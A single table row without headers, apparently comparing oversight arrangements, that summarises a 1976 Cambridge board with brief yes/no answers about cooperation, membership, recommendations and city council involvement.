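| Cambridge board, 1976 | No, but the halt encouraged cooperation | Yes | As members | Yes, as a recommendation | Through the city council |
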